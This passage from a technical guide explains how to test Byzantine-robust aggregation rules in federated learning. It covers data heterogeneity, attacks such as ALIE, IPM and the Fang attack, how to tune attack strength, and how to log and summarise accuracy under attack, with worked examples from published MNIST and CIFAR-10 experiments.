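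The table shows what one of ten agents might hold if every digit had exactly 6,000 images. The Dirichlet rows are made-up examples of typical draws in the per-agent version. The last column gives the chance that two random images from the same agent show the same digit, which puts the parameters on a common scale. That chance is q² + (1 − q)²/9 for biased groups and, averaged over many draws, (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) for the Dirichlet split. Gamma-similarity gives the same value as biased groups with q = 1 − 0.9γ.

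| Split | Images held of digits 0 to 9 | Same-digit chance |
|---|---|---|
| IID | about 600 of each | 10% |
| Dirichlet, α = 10 | 720, 480, 600, 780, 420, 660, 540, 360, 840, 600 | 11% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 120, 1,860, 0, 480, 1,020, 240, 1,560, 60, 600, 60 | 25% |
| Biased groups, q = 0.5 | 3,000 fours, about 333 of each other digit | 28% |
| Gamma-similarity, γ = 0.33 | 4,218 fours, 198 of each other digit | 50% |
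| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 0, 1,380, 0, 60, 3,840, 0, 540, 0, 180, 0 | 55% |
| Sorted by label | 6,000 fours | 100% |

Raising q makes the data more heterogeneous, while raising γ or α makes it less so. Two Dirichlet splits with the same α can differ a lot, so a test should use several random seeds for the split as well as for training.

All five methods control only which labels an agent holds and, in one case, how many images. Real agents also differ in other ways, such as the handwriting in each agent's images in FEMNIST. Zhang and colleagues note that research on defences has paid little attention to differences in the images themselves or in their quality.

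### Why heterogeneity helps an attacker

Honest agents' gradients differ for two reasons. Each agent computes its gradient on a random batch, which adds noise with variance σ², and each agent has its own data, which adds variance ζ² between agents. Larger batches and client momentum reduce σ² but leave ζ² unchanged. On sorted MNIST, for example, the gradient from the agent with the nines pushes the model towards answering "nine" for every image, and only the average across agents points towards a model that recognizes all the digits.

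False vectors are harder to detect when the honest ones are more spread out. If the honest values spread out twice as far, an attacker using ALIE can shift the false values twice as far without making them any more unusual. Li and colleagues therefore warn that ALIE can get past most robust rules when the agents' data differ enough.

Aggregators may also discard honest vectors that are rare. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which an odd number of agents alternately hold +1 and −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1 because they rely on there being a typical agent, and no agent's value is near the mean.

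A server that sees only the vectors can't solve this problem completely, because an unusual vector may come from an attacker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from the only agent that holds any nines, in which case the server should keep it. Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound. If a fraction δ of the agents is Byzantine, then for any training method there are problems on which the squared length of the final gradient is at least of order δζ², however long training lasts.

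The bound has an exception when a model is large enough to fit every honest agent's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero together, and false vectors become easier to spot as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach an optimum if δ and the remaining differences between agents are small enough. A network that can fit nearly all of MNIST comes close to this case, so results on harder data may be worse.

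### Accuracy lost with no attacker at all

Some robust rules fail on heterogeneous data even when every agent is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this on a version of MNIST that was sorted by label and long-tailed. Each digit had about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest. They trained a convolutional network for 4,500 steps without momentum. The last column shows the results with bucketing in pairs added.

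| Rule, no attack | IID | Heterogeneous | Heterogeneous, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.75% |

These figures understate the failure because the test set was long-tailed too. The two most common digits made up about 75% of it, and the three most common about 87%. As Karimireddy and colleagues point out, a model trained with the median that scores 80% has therefore learned to recognize only two or three digits. It would score 20% to 30% on the standard MNIST test set.

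The number of agents per digit explains why. The paper's settings list 24 agents for this test, although its main text gives 20. With 24, the most common digit fills about 12 agents, the next fills six and the third fills three. The other seven digits share the last three agents, so their gradients look like outliers under any rule that favours the majority.

The long tail makes this an extreme test, and Fang and colleagues saw a smaller drop in accuracy on ordinary MNIST with biased groups at q = 0.5. With no attack, their network's error rate was 4% with the plain average, 6% with the trimmed mean or the median, and 11% with Krum. Some of that gap comes from the rules themselves, since Krum also learns more slowly on IID data.

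An attacker can exploit the same weakness without sending anything that looks false. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all Byzantine agents copy one honest agent, so its data count several times over. They tested the attack on MNIST with equally common digits, 25 agents and five attackers. Even plain averaging reached only about 93% accuracy, because the runs lasted just 600 steps.

| Rule, mimic attack | IID | Sorted by label | Sorted, with bucketing |
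|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centered clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

The attack did almost no harm to IID training and little harm to the plain average. Without an attack-free run on the same sorted data, it's hard to say how much of the median's drop to 64% came from the attack and how much from the split.

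Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping based on these and other tests. But its accuracy stayed within about a point of the plain average's in every column of both tables, as it would if the clipping radius were too large to clip much. The mimic attack hardly hurts a plain average, so testing with it can't show whether the clipping had any effect.

Bucketing helped the other three rules considerably, though Krum remained poor. The benefit of bucketing depends on chance, since a random shuffle can put similar agents in the same bucket. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that bucketing therefore can't guarantee less heterogeneity in every round, even when all agents are honest. In that paper's experiments, nearest-neighbor mixing gave estimates consistently closer to the honest agents' mean than bucketing did.

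### Which attacks gain the most

Zhang and colleagues used FLPoison, their benchmark of attacks and defences, to measure the effect of heterogeneity across many attacks. The table gives their MNIST results under FedSGD, averaged over the defences. The heterogeneous data came from a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5.

| Attack | IID | Heterogeneous | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | −3.2 |
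| Mimic | 95.9% | 91.2% | −4.7 |
| ALIE | 88.7% | 31.6% | −57.1 |
| MinSum | 87.9% | 26.0% | −61.9 |
| MinMax | 87.2% | 27.6% | −59.6 |
| Fang attack | 67.6% | 45.9% | −21.7 |
| Inner product manipulation | 67.3% | 42.1% | −25.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | +8.2 |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 42.3% | −9.2 |

ALIE, MinSum and MinMax look almost harmless on IID data but are the three most damaging attacks on heterogeneous data. All three keep the false vector within the range of the honest ones, so they gain the most when heterogeneous data widens that range. MinSum, for example, places the false vector as far from the honest mean as it can while keeping its total squared distance to the honest vectors no larger than the largest such total for any honest vector. An experimenter who tests only on IID data could easily dismiss these attacks as weak.

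Gaussian noise did less damage on heterogeneous data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random noise and sign flipping do more damage when agents have similar data, because the disturbance then affects the whole model evenly. Their figures don't fit this well. Sign flipping did more damage on heterogeneous data in all four combinations of dataset and training loop, and so did Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which Zhang and colleagues lowered for some defences because they learned so slowly on heterogeneous data. A lower learning rate also shrinks the effect of noise.

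The pattern for ALIE also depends on the training loop. When agents trained for several local passes per round, average accuracy under ALIE was 53.1% on IID MNIST and 56.8% on the heterogeneous version. Under MinSum, accuracy still fell sharply, from 91.0% on the IID version to 24.5% on the heterogeneous one.

Averages over many defences also hide large differences between them. Under FedSGD on MNIST, the coordinate-wise median averaged 91.9% over the attacks with IID data and 52.3% with heterogeneous data. FLTrust, whose server compares each update with one computed on its own clean data, fell less, from 95.4% to 88.3%. A trusted reference helps because the server no longer has to rely on agreement among agents to identify honest updates.

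### One rule, two verdicts

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with both biased groups and a Dirichlet split. Of the 100 agents, 20 were Byzantine and used the Stat-Opt attack.

| Split | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased groups, q = 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Biased groups, q = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
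| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

The last row suggests that the trimmed mean copes poorly with heterogeneity, although the first two rows alone would suggest that it copes fairly well. A stronger attack, which adjusts its size every round, reduced the accuracy in the last row further, to 51%.

The arrangement of the agents probably matters more than how skewed each agent's data is. The Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 is less skewed than the biased groups at q = 0.9, since two images from the same agent share a class only 55% of the time, compared with about 81%. In the biased groups, each of the 100 agents has nearly the same class mix as nine others, so honest vectors form ten tight clusters. In the Dirichlet split, every agent has its own mix. Khan and colleagues describe the biased groups as locally IID and argue that the wider scatter under Dirichlet makes false vectors easier to hide.

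Differences in dataset size may add to the effect. On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues found that biased groups gave every agent about 500 images, usually from all ten classes. Their Dirichlet split gave agents widely varying numbers of images and classes, which they consider closer to real federated data such as FEMNIST. Under FedAvg, an agent with very few images sends erratic updates, and a rule that weights all agents equally gives those updates as much influence as any others. The experiment changed class mix and dataset size together, so it can't separate their effects. A Dirichlet split that gave every agent the same number of images would separate them.

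The Dirichlet split at a low α is a more demanding test of an aggregator than gamma-similarity, but gamma-similarity is easier to reproduce because it involves less randomness. With either split, publishing how many images of each class each agent held removes most of the ambiguity.

### Whether Byzantine agents hold data

An experimenter also has to decide whether to give the Byzantine agents any of the training images. Papers follow at least three conventions:

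| Convention | Used by | Data available to honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| All agents receive a share, and some are then compromised | Fang and colleagues | Only their own shares |
| Only honest agents receive a share | González and colleagues | The whole training set |
| Honest agents share the training set, and Byzantine agents can use all of it | Karimireddy and colleagues | The whole training set |

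The first convention replaces honest agents with attackers, which can remove whole classes from training when the data is heterogeneous. Suppose each of ten agents holds the images of a different digit, and two of the agents turn Byzantine. The honest agents then have no images of those two digits, so even a model trained with a perfect aggregator that removed both attackers would score only about 80% on the standard test set. That is nearly 20 points below an attack-free run on all ten agents, a loss that no aggregator could have prevented.

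Even a milder split can have this problem if the experimenter doesn't choose the Byzantine agents at random. Papers often number the Byzantine agents first, as Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do in their notation. Suppose code follows that numbering for 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine, in biased groups at q = 0.5, and also numbers the groups in order. The Byzantine agents would then fill the groups for zeros and ones, and the honest agents would keep 44% of the images of those two digits and 89% of the others. Choosing the Byzantine agents at random would leave the honest agents about 80% of the images of every digit.

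ByzFL, a library by González and colleagues, avoids the problem by splitting the data only among the honest agents. The experimenter sets the number of honest agents, and keeping it constant gives a fixed-honest design. Splitting the data this way suits attacks that need no images because they compute a false vector directly from the honest agents' vectors.

Other attacks do need data, so the convention changes the attack itself. In label flipping, Byzantine agents train on wrong labels. With sorted data, an attacker limited to its own share might mislabel only nines, while one with the whole training set can mislabel every digit. The second attacker's gradient draws on all ten digits, so it may look more typical than any honest agent's gradient. This probably explains why Krum without bucketing selected a Byzantine vector in almost every round when Karimireddy and colleagues tested label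 flipping with 20 agents.

The Byzantine agents' data also matter when an attacker can't see the honest agents' vectors and has to estimate them. Fang and colleagues gave such an attacker only the models that the compromised agents had trained on their own shares of the data. Against the trimmed mean on MNIST, this attacker raised the network's error rate from 6% to 14%, while one who saw everything raised it to 23%. Experiments that give Byzantine agents no data can't simulate this weaker, more realistic attacker.

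Whichever convention applies, the most useful attack-free reference is a run on the honest agents alone, with the same data they hold in the attacked run. On heterogeneous data, it's worth making that run twice, once with the plain average and once with the rule under test. In the long-tailed test, the median scored 18 points below the average without any attack, so measuring an attack on the median against the average's score would wrongly attribute those points to the attack.

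### Handing out overlapping data

In some systems the server owns the data and distributes them only to speed up training. It can then reduce heterogeneity by giving the same images to several agents. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, propose a design of this kind:

1. The server divides the training data into M subsets and gives each agent r of them, arranged so that any two agents have r²/M subsets in common.
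2. In each round, every honest agent computes one gradient per subset. It divides each gradient by the number of agents that hold that subset, adds up the results and sends the sum.
3. The server applies an ordinary robust aggregator to the vectors it receives.

For example, 100 MNIST subsets of 600 images can be allocated at random among 100 agents so that each subset goes to r = 20 agents and each agent holds 20 subsets. Each agent then has 12,000 images and shares an average of 2,400 of them with any other agent. An honest agent sends the average of its 20 subset gradients, and these averages differ from each other only about a fifth as much as the single-subset gradients would. Honest vectors are therefore closer together, which makes false ones easier to detect. Li, Xiao and Skoglund prove that the remaining training error falls as the overlap grows.

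The drawback is that every agent in the example does 20 times as much computation per round. Older methods, known as gradient coding, use overlap to identify the Byzantine agents and recover the exact gradient, but they need even more overlap. These methods don't suit standard federated learning, where the data can't leave the agents.

Li, Xiao and Skoglund also assume that a new random set of agents is Byzantine in each round. They call this the strongest form of attack because the server can't learn over time which agents to distrust. With heterogeneous data, however, this attack is weaker in one respect, because every agent contributes its images in some rounds, whereas a fixed set of attackers can permanently remove a digit from training. A fair comparison with ordinary splitting should therefore use the same Byzantine agents and the same total computation in both designs.

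## Choosing and tuning the attacks

A robust aggregation rule can look excellent or useless depending on which attack it faces and how strong the attack is. Testing suites offer much the same short list of attacks. Most of these attacks have a strength parameter that sets how far a false vector lies from the honest ones. Papers often fix this parameter at one value for every rule, which can favour some rules over others.

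### What the attacker knows

In presenting their Blades suite, Li and colleagues sort attacks into five levels by what the attacker knows and controls:

1. The attacker can change an agent's training data but knows nothing about the model.
2. The attacker fully controls an agent and can replace what it sends.
3. Several Byzantine agents share information and coordinate.
4. The attacker also knows something about the honest agents, such as their vectors.
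5. The attacker knows everything, including the server's aggregator.

The table gives the highest level each attack uses. In the formulas, ḡ is the mean of the honest vectors in the current round, and s is their standard deviation in each coordinate. Mimic and MinSum, which Li and colleagues don't classify, are at level 4 because both need the honest vectors.

| Attack | What a Byzantine agent sends | Level |
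|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The gradient on its own images, with each label l changed to 9 − l | 1 |
| Gaussian noise | Random entries with mean 0 and variance σ² | 2 |
| Sign flipping | −λg, where g is its own gradient | 2 |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest agent's vector | 4 |
| ALIE | ḡ − z·s | 4 |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | −ε·ḡ | 4 |
| MinMax, MinSum | ḡ + γp, with γ as large as a distance limit allows | 4 |
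| Fang attack | A vector built to defeat a particular aggregator | 5 |

Li and colleagues point out that attackers at the first three levels must balance the damage they do against the risk of detection. They accept that level 5 is rarely realistic, but consider it worth testing because it exposes weaknesses in a defence. Some attacks need less information than the table indicates. ALIE, for example, needs only ḡ and s, which Byzantine agents can estimate from their own data if all agents hold similar images.

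### Noise, flipped signs and flipped labels

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so its effects partly cancel over time. It harms the plain average by swamping the honest gradients. If f of n agents send independent noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, the average picks up a random vector of length about σ√(fd)/n, where d is the number of model parameters. For 12 attackers among 50 agents and a model with 80,000 parameters, this length is roughly 20σ. Raising σ damages the average more but also makes the noise easier for a robust rule to reject.

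In a sign-flipping attack, each attacker sends the honest gradient multiplied by −λ, aiming to push the model up the loss instead of down. If f of the n agents are attackers and all agents hold similar data, the plain average keeps a fraction (n − f − λf)/n of the honest gradient. With 12 attackers among 50 agents and λ = 1, that fraction is 52%, so the model still learns at about half speed. The attackers reverse the average's direction only if λ exceeds 38/12, or about 3.2.

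Papers use the name "sign flipping" for two different attacks. In Li and colleagues' version, each attacker flips the sign of its own gradient. In the ByzFL library, all attackers send the honest mean with its sign reversed, which is the same as IPM with ε = 1 and requires level 4 knowledge. The difference matters for Krum, which selects vectors with close neighbours. ByzFL's attackers send identical vectors, which form the tightest cluster the server receives, whereas separately flipped gradients are as scattered as honest ones.

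Label flipping produces real gradients of moderate size, which makes it a plausible model of corrupted data but usually a mild attack. The median withstood it in Yin and colleagues' MNIST test. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) suggest this is because gradients from wrong labels probably fall on both sides of the honest ones, so they don't push the median consistently one way.

### Hiding among the honest vectors

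Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced ALIE in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which describes the attack as making limited changes to many parameters. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the usual strength is the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − f),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies below its mean plus z standard deviations.

With n = 50 and f = 12, a majority is 26 agents, so the 12 attackers need 14 honest agents whose values in a given coordinate are further from the mean than the false value, in the same direction. That leaves 24 of the 38 honest agents on the other side, so the bound is 24/38 = 0.632, which gives z ≈ 0.34. The 12 false values and the 14 honest ones beyond them make up a majority, so the median typically lands on the false value. The number of honest values beyond it varies by chance, which reduces the median's average shift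 to about 0.28 standard deviations.

A shift of this size is small in any one round, but it accumulates because it always points the same way. If the median is off by 0.28 standard deviations per round, the errors add up to 28 standard deviations over 100 rounds. The mean of 38 honest values has a random error of about 0.16 standard deviations per round, but these errors partly cancel and add up to only about 1.6 over the same 100 rounds. Honest gradients counteract the drift less well late in training, when their mean is close to zero in many coordinates but the batch noise remains. Where the mean is smaller than the shift, the median can take the wrong sign and move the model the wrong way.

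ALIE also works against Krum. Suppose the honest vectors vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The expected squared distance between two honest vectors is then 2dσ², while the squared distance from a false vector is about 1.11dσ² to an honest one and zero to another false one. Krum scores each vector by summing its 36 smallest squared distances to the others, which gives about 28dσ² for a false vector and 61dσ² for an honest one. It selects the vector with the lowest score, which is a false one.

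*A Little Is Enough* reports that colluding agents making up less than 25% of the total could lower accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by 50%.

MinMax and MinSum set their strength from distances instead of a count of agents. Both start at ḡ and move in a direction p, which can be the negative of ḡ, of its signs or of s. MinMax takes the largest step that keeps the malicious vector's distance to every honest vector no larger than the largest distance between two honest vectors. MinSum similarly limits the sum of squared distances to the honest vectors.

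If the honest vectors scatter evenly in many dimensions, both limits allow a shift of about one standard deviation per coordinate. That is three times ALIE's shift in the example, which fits Li and colleagues' observation that MinMax usually produces larger deviations. Larger deviations do more harm if they get past the defence, but some defences detect them more easily. ALIE's shift can be the larger one when there are many attackers. With 24 attackers among 50 agents, its formula gives z ≈ 1.43, more than MinMax would use.

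Mimic sends nothing unusual at all, and it does little harm unless agents hold different data.

### Reversing the direction

Guarantees for robust rules usually limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean. Xie and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because gradient descent depends on direction. A small step reduces the loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point broadly the same way. The gradient shrinks as training converges, so an error of constant size can eventually make the inner product negative.

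IPM attackers aim for this by sending −ε·ḡ. In an example from Xie and colleagues, each gradient is a single number. Six honest agents send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, whose mean is 0.217, and three attackers all send −0.1, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.46. Krum selects the value with the lowest score. The attackers' value scores 0.0244 and the best honest value scores 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1 and the model moves the wrong way.

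If the attackers used ε = 10 instead, they would send −2.17. Krum would reject that value and output 0.14, an honest value with the correct sign. The median of the nine numbers is 0.02 in both cases.

### Building an attack for one aggregator

Fang and colleagues designed versions of their attack for particular rules. Khan and colleagues call it Stat-Opt. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, give simple recipes for two versions, which use the mean of the gradients that all agents would have sent honestly:

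- **Against Krum**, all attackers send this mean minus λ times its signs. They start with λ = 1 and keep halving it until Krum selects one of their vectors or λ falls below 0.0001.
- **Against the trimmed mean**, the attackers send the smallest of the honest gradients' values in each coordinate where the mean is positive, and the largest where it is negative.

The trimmed-mean version never sends a value outside the honest range. It exploits the bias shown in the four-agent worked example, where trimming discarded a high honest value along with the low false one.

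A tailored attack can also adjust its direction and size to the data. Khan and colleagues describe Dyn-Opt, which adds a perturbation to the honest mean and searches in each round for the largest one that still gets past the aggregator. It was the stronger attack in their Fashion-MNIST tests of the trimmed mean.

### Why one fixed strength is unfair

The most damaging attack strength depends on the aggregator. The table shows this for ALIE with 12 attackers among 50 agents, assuming that honest values are independent and normally distributed with the same spread in every coordinate. Each entry is the average shift of the aggregate in one coordinate, measured in standard deviations of the honest values.

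| Rule | z = 0.34 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Krum | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 |

At z = 0.34, the plain average looks the most robust of the three, which may help explain why it beat the median and the trimmed mean in Li and colleagues' ALIE test. At z = 3, the average shifts the most, and Krum looks immune because it now selects an honest vector. The median barely changes beyond z = 1 because it doesn't depend on how extreme the false values are. A test at any single strength would therefore reflect the choice of z as much as the rules.

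Xie and colleagues found the same problem in training runs with IPM on CIFAR-10. They used 25 agents, 12 of them Byzantine when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. The median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at 10. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, and Krum is safest against vectors that long.

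### Searching for the strongest setting

ByzFL includes versions of ALIE and IPM, called Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM, that tune their strength automatically. According to González and colleagues, the attack tries a grid of strengths on the current honest vectors, runs the aggregator on each candidate, and sends the one that puts the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. Each aggregator is therefore tested against a strength tuned to it. Because the attacker must run the server's aggregator, these attacks assume level 5 knowledge.

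The largest deviation in one round doesn't necessarily lead to the lowest final accuracy. In the ALIE example, Krum at z = 3 returns an honest vector that is about one standard deviation per coordinate from the honest mean. At z = 0.34, it returns a false vector only a third as far away. A search for the largest deviation that tried just these two values would select z = 3, even though honest vectors' errors cancel over many rounds while false vectors' errors accumulate. A finer grid would avoid this mistake, because Krum still returns false vectors up to about z = 1.37, where the deviation is larger than an honest vector's.

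The search also doesn't account for direction. Xie and colleagues ran the median with ε = −10, so the attackers sent ten times the honest mean in the correct direction. In coordinates where these false values lie outside the honest range, the median returns the most extreme honest value on that side. At ε = 10 it returns the most extreme honest value on the opposite side, so the aggregate is about as far from the honest mean in both cases. But training failed at ε = 10 and succeeded at ε = −10. A search for IPM should therefore exclude negative ε or select for a negative inner product instead of distance.

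A slower but more reliable check is to repeat the whole training run at several fixed strengths and report the lowest final accuracy. For IPM, the four values that Xie and colleagues used for Krum are a reasonable start. Either way, the evaluation needs more than one type of attack. In an example by González and colleagues with two attackers and highly heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean did well under Opt-ALIE but poorly under two other attacks, even with clipping and nearest-neighbor mixing.

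### Are simple attacks weak?

Two large comparisons seem to disagree about which attacks do the most damage. Li and colleagues found that label flipping and sign flipping did little harm to most aggregators on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while ALIE and MinMax caused large losses. Zhang and colleagues, whose FLPoison benchmark covers 17 defences, concluded that Gaussian noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack were the most effective overall. The table gives the FLPoison accuracies, averaged over the defences, two training loops, and both IID and heterogeneous data.

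| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Fang attack | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| MinMax | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| MinSum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| IPM | 56.4% | 65.5% |

The conclusion about simple attacks comes mainly from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, seven of the eight attacks fall between 56.4% and 66.5%, and Gaussian noise is the weakest of those seven. The gaps between most of them are too small to support a ranking.

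Differences in strength probably explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's poor performance to the small z from the standard formula and say it needs manual tuning. They appear to have used 4 attackers among 20 agents on CIFAR-10, which gives z ≈ 0.16, and 24 among 50 on MNIST, which gives 1.43. ALIE would then have been about nine times as strong on MNIST. Li and colleagues' sample code for ALIE uses a full standard deviation. If their experiments did too, their attack was about six times as strong as the one Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10.

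Sign flipping does more damage as the share of attackers grows. With λ = 1 and 24 attackers among 50 agents, the plain average keeps only 4% of the honest gradient. With 12 attackers among 60 agents, the highest share in Li and colleagues' momentum tests, it keeps 60%. Zhang and colleagues tested a selection of defences on MNIST and found that as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48%, average accuracy fell by 35% under sign flipping, 31% under the Fang attack and 15% under Gaussian noise.

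The two groups also tested different defences. Zhang and colleagues tested 17, several of them designed against backdoors, and note that noise and sign flipping can disrupt defences that rely only on detecting outliers. The averages also don't show how the damage is distributed across defences. Under FedSGD with IID MNIST data, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by an average of 39 points. Every defence might have lost that much, or 45% of them might have fallen to chance level while the others lost nothing. Simple attacks are more likely to produce the second pattern, because a rule tends either to reject an obvious false vector or to let it do great damage.

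Another explanation for the strength of Gaussian noise, from Zhang and colleagues, is that honest updates come to look Gaussian as training converges. But they also say that the variance of these updates shrinks over time, which should make noise of a fixed size easier to spot.

Li and colleagues also saw exceptions on Fashion-MNIST, with noise and with sign flipping over many local steps. So simple attacks can be dangerous, especially when there are many attackers or a defence has an obvious gap. Neither study shows that an aggregation rule that survives simple attacks is robust.

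### The case for tailored attacks

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise, label flipping or sign flipping. They recommend testing every defence against strong published attacks and against a new attack tailored to that defence.

In their MNIST experiments, Zhao and colleagues divided the images equally among 500 agents and tried four attacks: sign flipping, the two versions of the Fang attack, and one designed for their own aggregator. With 40% of the agents Byzantine, Krum did relatively well under three of these but failed under the version of the Fang attack built for Krum. Without that version, Krum could have appeared fairly robust.

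Zhao and colleagues' own rule is a compromise between the plain average and the geometric median. A vector's pull grows with its distance from the aggregate up to a threshold T and then stays constant. The attack designed for this rule moves each Byzantine agent's own gradient by exactly T, spread equally over all coordinates. The rule performed well under all four attacks. Including an attack on their own method was good practice, but they tried only one attack size, so a stronger attack may exist.

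Khan and colleagues built a tailored attack on FLDetector, the defence that compares each agent's update with a prediction. Their attackers make the same prediction as the server and add a perturbation about as large as the average gap between predicted and actual updates, so the perturbation looks like ordinary prediction error. Some attackers escaped detection in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset, training loop and share of attackers. FLDetector also removed some honest agents. The earlier tests with corrupted data had shown neither problem on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

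### Choosing a suite

A useful test needs at least four attacks that work in different ways. The following choices would suit most aggregators:

| Type | Suggested attack | Strengths to try |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Sign flipping of each attacker's own gradient | λ = 1, and a value large enough to reverse the plain average |
| Variance-based | ALIE | The standard z, and a search over a fine grid |
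| Direction-based | IPM | Several values of ε from 0.1 to 10 |
| Tailored | A version of the Fang attack, or a new attack on the rule under test | A separate search for each rule |

Mimic is worth adding when agents hold different data, and label flipping when corrupted data is a realistic concern. The evaluation should include the plain average as a baseline, tested under the same attacks.

Computing time limits how many attacks an experimenter can run. Zhang and colleagues found that, for a small network on MNIST, a round with the Fang attack took 97 times as long as one without an attack, because the attack runs Krum repeatedly. ALIE and IPM take much less time at a fixed strength, but searching over strengths multiplies the number of times the aggregator has to run. One way to save time is to eliminate weak aggregators with fast attacks and reserve the slow searches for the rest.

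Along with each attack's name, papers should report its strength or, if the attack searches for one, the grid and the quantity it maximizes. Printed formulas can contain mistakes, and publishing the attack code removes the resulting ambiguity. Li and colleagues' formula for ALIE has the honest mean where the standard deviation should be, so it would rescale the mean instead of shifting it by the honest spread. Zhang and colleagues' formula for IPM has a sum instead of a mean, so with 38 honest agents the same ε would give a vector 38 times as long.

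The report should also give n and f, what the attackers could see, and the round when the attack began. Xie and colleagues let the model train normally before attacking. By then its gradients are likely to be smaller, so a false vector can reverse the aggregate more easily than at the start of training.

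## Recording accuracy under attack

An attacked training run produces a curve of accuracy over many rounds, but a results table usually has room for only one number per run. Papers differ in how they summarize the curve, and the same run can look like a success under one convention and a failure under another. Saving the whole curve lets experimenters compute every common summary later and lets readers check the reported one.

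### What to log

The basic record is the server model's accuracy on clean test images, measured at regular intervals and after the last round. González and colleagues' sample configuration for ByzFL trains on MNIST for 800 steps and tests every 50, which gives 16 measurements. Malinovsky and colleagues also tested every 50 rounds on MNIST, but their runs lasted only 300 rounds, so each curve has about six points, and a model could fail and recover between two of them. A small network classifies the 10,000 MNIST test images quickly, so testing every ten rounds is usually practical.

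The training loss, averaged over the honest agents, can show damage before accuracy drops. If a model's confidence in the correct digit falls from 99% to 51%, its prediction stays the same, but the cross-entropy loss for that image rises from 0.01 to 0.67. A loss that explodes or becomes undefined is also a sign of numerical trouble in the network, which readers can't distinguish from other failures using an accuracy curve alone.

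The third record is the length of the mean honest gradient, ‖ḡ‖, which shows how strongly the honest data still push the model in some direction. In a simulation the experimenter can see every honest vector, so it costs little to record how well the aggregator's output a matches their mean. One useful measure is

⟨a, ḡ⟩ / ‖ḡ‖².

This ratio equals 1 when the output moves the model as far along the honest direction as the honest mean would, and is negative when the output moves the model the wrong way. The attacker in Malinovsky and colleagues' four-candidate test used it to choose a false vector, but it works equally well as a diagnostic.

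The last item is an attack-free run with the same honest agents, data split and random seed. The same seed doesn't guarantee that the two runs match. If an attack draws random noise from the generator that also shuffles the training images, then from the first attacked round onwards the honest agents will see different batches than in the attack-free run. Using separate generators for the initial weights, the split, the batches, the aggregator and the attack prevents this.

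### One run, several scores

In an invented example, two training runs under attack last 800 rounds each, with accuracy tested every 50 rounds. Run A reaches 97% at round 300, then deteriorates, and its last five measurements are 24%, 13%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Run B uses a different aggregator and learns more slowly, and its last five are 93%, 94%, 94%, 95% and 95%. Without an attack, both setups finish at 98%.

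| Summary | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 10% | 95% |
| Maximum over training | 97% | 95% |
| Mean of the last five measurements | 13.4% | 94.2% |
| Test accuracy at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy | about 97% | about 95% |
| Drop in final accuracy from the attack-free run | 88 points | 3 points |

Two of the five summaries rank Run A first, although it ends at 10%, the chance level.

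Final accuracy is the natural default because it measures the model that training produces. However, accuracy often swings from round to round under attack, so the result depends partly on when the run stops. Averaging the last few measurements reduces this dependence. The experimenter should fix the number of measurements in advance, because a longer window would raise Run A's average by including rounds from before it failed.

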